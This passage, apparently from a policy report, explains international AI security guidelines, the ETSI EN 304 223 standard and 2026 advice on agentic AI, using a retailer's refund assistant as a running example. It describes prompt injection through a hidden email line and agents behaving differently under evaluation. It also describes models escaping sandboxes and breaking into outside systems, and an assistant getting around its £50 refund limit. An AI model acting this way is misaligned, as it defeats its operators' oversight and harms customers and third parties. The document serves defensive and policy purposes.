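The detector also misses two attacks a month, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the detector, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Attackers who learn from each failure may do better. Detection is therefore useful as a warning, but the retailer still needs the limits in the refund and lookup tools to contain the attacks the detector misses.

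### Updating the system and sharing lessons

The agencies recommend automatic updates by default, but they also want providers to treat major changes to a model, its data or its prompts as new versions and test them accordingly. These recommendations can conflict. An automatic fix for a flaw in the web server is usually welcome, but an automatic change of language model could make the assistant grant more refunds or become easier to trick.

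The retailer should ask the model's maker for a versioned API, which lets customers stay on one version while they test the next. The retailer can then rerun its red-team attacks and a fixed set of ordinary questions before switching. Even a one-sentence change to the system prompt needs the same tests. The retailer should also record which model, prompt and data were live on each date, with the test results, to help it trace any change in the assistant's behaviour to a change in the system.

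The last of the 17 guidelines is to collect and share lessons. The agencies want providers to join groups that exchange security information and to give outside researchers permission to look for flaws and report them. The retailer could publish an address for reports and rules for testing, such as what researchers may test and that they may use only their own accounts. It should log when each report arrived, who answered it and when developers fixed the flaw. The process has failed if a researcher publishes a flaw after weeks without a reply.

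### When the system is an AI agent

The retailer's assistant, with its two tools, is a simple AI agent. More capable agents plan long series of steps, remember earlier work, choose among many tools and pass tasks to other agents. The 2023 guidelines offer little advice on such agents beyond restricting the actions that AI components can trigger. The agencies told providers to consider what happens if a component "behaves unexpectedly", but most of their advice is about defending against attackers.

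On 1 May 2026, six agencies from the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published fuller advice (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners, 2026) divides the risks into five categories. The examples here apply them to the retailer.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
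| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | The assistant can read every customer's orders |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for instance because the system checks permissions only at start-up | A manager withdraws a permission at noon, but the assistant keeps using it until the next restart |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | The retailer tells the assistant to reduce complaints, so it gives a refund to everyone who grumbles |
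| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | A stock agent wrongly lists a sofa as discontinued, and the assistant cancels orders for it |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Three agents handle a refund, and the logs do not show which one approved it |

One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the retailer's case. An organisation lets an agent sort customer support requests and adds another company's scheduling component without properly checking its access. An attacker takes over the component, uses the agent's old permissions to reach account functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. To prevent this, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent a separate identity, checking permissions at every request, and putting barriers between agents. They also recommend preventing agents from altering the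 logs.

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would rule out the retailer's assistant, which handles addresses and money. But they do not say exactly which tasks count as low-risk. They tell organisations to classify each action by its likely harm and reversibility, and to increase an agent's freedom in stages.

The retailer could start by letting the assistant draft replies for staff to send. If that went well, the assistant could answer delivery questions on its own, then open refund requests, and only later issue small refunds. After a serious mistake, the retailer should move the assistant back a stage. The agencies insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

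Agents are also harder to test. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave with real customers. They suggest having several agents approve moderate-risk actions, but the same trick might work on all of those agents if they are built on the same model.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reported that the NCSC's own advice that spring was to "start small", apply existing security controls and plan for failure. On 20 August the NCSC published interim advice in response to several incidents in which AI systems had acted without authorisation. According to Heaton's *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (2026), the NCSC wants organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. The agent could be limited to making suggestions,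 act with a person approving each step, or act alone.

The August advice put more emphasis on containing the agent itself. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reported that the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model. For riskier uses, it recommended running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with access only to what the task requires, and blocking any network connection that has not been approved. It warned that an agent might find weaknesses in the sandbox and escape. It also called for short-lived credentials, a named person responsible for each agent's operation, and a way to stop the agent immediately. The retailer would need a switch that cuts off the whole assistant, in addition to the one that stops refunds.

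Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had disclosed that AI models escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into outside organisations' systems. In October, NIST (the US standards institute), NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance (Johnson, 2026). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses the US government's now-preferred term for AI, contains ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they say it may also apply to those that deploy them.

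NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's rules or security measures. They exclude actions that result mainly from prompt injection, because an attacker gave the instruction in those cases. If a hidden line in an email makes the retailer's assistant issue a refund, that is an ordinary security incident. But if the assistant finds its own way around the £50 limit to close a complaint, that could be a control incident. The retailer's incident plan should cover both, because the staff who first see a strange refund will not know whether an attacker was involved.

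## How the guidelines were received and turned into a testable standard

When the guidelines were launched in November 2023, the NCSC described them as the first of their kind to be agreed globally, and Alejandro Mayorkas, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, called them a "historic agreement". A senior US official told Satter and Bartz that they were the most detailed international agreement yet on keeping AI safe from rogue actors.

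Journalists were less impressed. Satter and Bartz counted the guidelines among a series of government initiatives on AI, few of which "carry teeth", and found most of the recommendations general. They also noted that the agencies had avoided harder questions, such as which uses of AI are appropriate and how companies gather their training data. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) described the text as a "curious collection of common sense suggestions" that mostly repeated long-held security principles. The writer would not call the guidelines "historic", but thought that managers could use them to write their own security playbook and train newcomers.

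The critics were largely right about the content. Keeping backups, controlling access and managing technical debt are good practice for any software. The advice on poisoned data and untrusted model files was more specific to AI, but the agencies often asked only for "appropriate" measures. Two retailers could both say they had followed the advice on checking inputs, even if one blocked a single suspicious phrase and the other redesigned its refund tool. Loose wording also invites misreading. Kevin Surace, chair of the start-up Token, told SiliconANGLE that the guidelines addressed bias in models, although the agencies had put fairness out of scope.

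More exact guidelines would probably have won fewer signatures. Agencies from 18 countries with different laws and industries had to accept every line, and would have found it much harder to agree on, say, a maximum number of queries per customer. The NCSC also wanted the guidelines to suit both systems built from scratch and systems built on other companies' tools. General advice can also last longer. The recommendation to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, for example, became more useful as AI agents spread.

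The cost of this generality is that nobody can check whether a provider has complied. The UK government set out to fix that.

### From advice to a European Standard

DSIT proposed a voluntary code of practice, followed by an international standard based on it, and consulted on the plan from 15 May to 9 August 2024. Of those who responded, 80% supported the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures cover only people interested enough to reply, and they don't show whether the measures work or what they cost.

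The code, which DSIT published on 31 January 2025, builds on the 2023 guidelines. It has 13 principles, each divided into numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, as is usual in technical standards. Because the code is voluntary, "shall" binds only an organisation that chooses to follow it.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body based in France, then published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and put it through the approval procedure for European Standards that autumn. ETSI adopted the resulting standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. It has 13 principles and 72 provisions, of which 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only recommendations.

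Once a European standards body adopts a European Standard, national standards bodies must publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. For EN 304 223, the deadline for both was 30 September 2026.

Those duties fall on standards bodies, not on companies. A company has to follow a European Standard only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. For example, the furniture retailer could require compliance with EN 304 223 in its contract with the language model's maker. Under EU law, if the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. ETSI mentions the EU AI Act only to explain how the roles in EN 304 223 correspond to those in the Act.

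### How the wording changed

These examples compare three of the 2023 guidelines with the matching provisions.

| 2023 guideline | Provision in EN 304 223 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Document your data, models and prompts: record the sources of training data | 5.2.4-2: developers document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it | Shall |
| The same guideline | 5.2.4-2.1: the record includes at least the source, such as the web address of a scraped page, and the date and time of collection | Should |
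| Secure your infrastructure: control access to APIs, models and data | 5.2.2-2: developers who offer an API to outsiders apply controls against attacks through it, for example limits on the rate of access | Shall, with rate limits as an example |
| Protect your model continuously: publish hashes or signatures for model files and datasets | 5.2.4-1.2: developers release hashes for the model components they make available to others | Shall |

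The provision on web addresses helps developers trace poisoned data, which they usually discover after training, if at all. If somebody reports that attackers altered a web page in March, a developer with good records can check whether it copied the page after the change. But the provision is only a recommendation, and a developer could meet the requirement above it with a much vaguer account of its sources.

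The provision on hashes is firmer than the original advice but narrower. ETSI requires hashes for model components but does not mention datasets or digital signatures, which offer stronger protection than hashes.

Some provisions are much easier to test than others. An assessor can find out in minutes whether a developer has published a hash. ETSI requires that an AI system receive only the permissions it needs to function, which an assessor can check by listing the retailer assistant's tools and asking which task needs each one. But ETSI also requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks". If David C is right that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, no assessor could confirm that the retailer's assistant fully meets this requirement. The assessor could only check that the retailer had tested the assistant and limited the damage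 a successful attack could do.

The ETSI standard contains no numerical pass marks, such as a maximum query rate or a minimum number of test attacks. A companion document, TS 104 216, covers conformance assessment, a set method for checking a system against the standard's provisions. Another, TR 104 128, gives examples of how to implement the provisions. Assessors will still need judgement, and two could reasonably disagree about whether a control is strong enough.

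### What the standard added and left out

The 2023 guidelines placed most duties on a single provider. ETSI divides them mainly among three roles:

- **Developers** create or adapt an AI model or system.
- **System operators** deploy the system or maintain it.
- **Data custodians** control who may use the data and protect its integrity.

One organisation can have several roles. The language model's maker is a developer. The retailer is also a developer, because it built the assistant, and it is both a system operator and the custodian of its order records. A retailer that bought a finished assistant would still be a system operator, with duties to test the assistant before launch, keep logs and give customers guidance on using it. Under the 2023 guidelines, such a retailer would have been mainly a user, whom the provider was supposed to protect.

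ETSI also turned the advice about passing on warnings into a requirement. Developers must tell system operators about threats the developers cannot resolve, and system operators must tell the people who use the system. An organisation must investigate an outside provider before relying on it, and should make sure that the provider follows the standard. The retailer can therefore use the standard as a recognised list of questions for the model's maker, but cannot force it to answer. The standard has no provision for how two developers should divide a risk that neither controls alone.

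A new principle covers human responsibility. Developers should make a system's outputs easy for people to assess. If an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk, it must build technical measures to support that oversight. The retailer relies on staff to approve large refunds, so it might show them the order history and the customer's original message beside each request. The other four provisions under this principle are only recommendations.

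Secure disposal also has its own principle. An organisation that retires a system must involve its data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The 2023 guidelines covered retirement plans more briefly, as part of managing technical debt.

The standard omits the guidelines' heading on technical debt, and none of its 72 provisions uses the term. Technical debt may have been too hard to turn into a requirement, since every system has some. More surprisingly, no provision requires systems to be secure by default.

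The guidelines clearly influenced the ETSI standard, which cites them under seven of its 13 principles and has several headings almost identical to theirs, including "Document data, models and prompts". ETSI also drew on many other sources, including documents from Google, Amazon, Nvidia, and the German and Australian cyber security agencies.

### How the guidelines fit with other frameworks

A provider will come across several other documents on AI or software security, most of which serve a different purpose from the guidelines. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes three of those discussed below: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE; and the work on agents by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice.

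| Document | Purpose | Possible use at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| NIST Secure Software Development Framework | Sets out good practice for developing any software securely | Reviewing the refund tool's ordinary code |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Helps an organisation govern, map, measure and manage the risks of AI, including risks outside security | Deciding who may accept the risk of fraudulent refunds |
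| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogues attackers' methods against AI systems, with real cases and defences | Finding gaps in the threat model |
| OWASP's top-ten lists | Rank the main risks for particular kinds of system, such as AI agents | Planning tests of the assistant |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Sets requirements for managing information security across an organisation, which an auditor can certify | Showing business partners that the whole company manages security |
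| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Sets legal requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cyber security of high-risk AI systems | Probably none, unless the retailer also used AI for something like choosing job applicants |

The guidelines are more specific to AI than ISO/IEC 27001 or the Secure Software Development Framework, but give much less detail about attacks than ATLAS does. The retailer could use the guidelines to decide what it needs to do at each stage, and then turn to the more specialised documents for help doing it. Unlike the others, Article 15 is law, and it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

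### A test of 16 frameworks

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared how well 16 security and governance frameworks cover systems in which several AI agents work together. They wrote an 86-chapter description of such systems and used generative AI to list possible threats to each part. This produced about 1,700 candidates, which an expert reviewed. They arranged the threats under 193 main items in nine categories and scored each framework against every item on a three-point scale.

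The OWASP initiative on AI agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had set an average score of 2 as the minimum they expected, but the average across all 16 frameworks was only 1.231 for risks from agents' unpredictable behaviour and 1.340 for data leaks. Five items were not covered by any framework.

The leading framework's overall score of 65.3% may overstate its coverage. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covered a majority of any single category, which is hard to reconcile with that score. A likely explanation is that the scale runs from 1 to 3 and that they divided the average score by 3. An average of 1.96 would then give 65.3%, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33.3%. If a framework that covered nothing got 0% instead, the leader would get 48% (0.96 ÷ 2).

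The results for official documents similar to the 2023 guidelines show that a broad document can receive many moderate scores without telling a developer what to build, while a narrower one may be more useful for the subject it covers. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework received moderate scores in 84 categories, mostly because it gives organisations broad duties to identify and manage risks. An accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office received the same moderate score in all 79 categories assessed, although it contains no specific technical controls. A May 2025 document on AI data security, from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies, scored above the minimum in only 19 subcategories but received the top score for protecting training data.

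The study has other limitations. Its list of threats came from an AI model, and Nguyen and colleagues describe an initial review by only one professional, whose stated qualification was an Nvidia certificate in agentic AI. They also told the model to explain how each threat differed from those already known for single AI models, so the list leaves out much of what the 2023 guidelines were written to prevent. A low score on it would be weak evidence against a general text from 2023, especially for a provider such as the retailer, which runs only one agent. The study gives better evidence that organisations running many connected agents need more specialised advice.

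### Use of the guidelines

Support for the guidelines is much easier to show than their use. The companies that helped draft them did not have to follow them, and respondents could support DSIT's plan without having to adopt the code.

The guidelines are voluntary, so providers do not have to disclose whether they follow them. Measuring the guidelines' effect on security would be even harder than finding out who follows them, because researchers would need to compare similar providers that did and did not follow the advice, using reliable records of attacks on both. Providers that follow the guidelines may also keep better logs and so discover more attacks, which could make them look less secure than their competitors.

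The lead agencies promised to review the text regularly, but ETSI was still citing the 2023 version in December 2025. The agencies published their 2026 advice on AI agents in separate documents, so a provider that reads only the original guidelines will miss much of the newer advice.

### Plans for compulsory reporting in the UK

The last of the 17 guidelines encourages providers to share lessons voluntarily. The UK government is now considering using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to make reporting of some AI incidents compulsory. The bill deals mainly with essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so it would probably not cover the furniture retailer.

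The idea came up in Parliament before the government adopted it. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), a record of the debate, shows that on 5 February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports should state whether machine learning had failed in a way not previously seen in that sector. His amendment included failures even if someone had prevented their effects. Such near misses can reveal a weakness before it causes harm. For example, if the retailer's £50 limit stopped a series of fraudulent refunds, the retailer would lose nothing, but other companies could still learn from the attempt.

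The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that the government would explore how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The government also wanted to protect essential services against AI systems that escape human oversight, a risk that the 2023 guidelines barely discuss. A week later, it tabled an amendment on AI cyber security incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

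Critics disagreed about whether the bill went too far or not far enough. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that a clause tabled that month would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A House of Lords committee wanted regulation to cover more organisations. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported on 16 November that the committee had warned that the bill did not introduce the security standards the country needed.

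The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). If the bill passes, organisations will still have to wait for the details of any AI reporting duty, because the government plans to consult industry and set further rules in secondary legislation.
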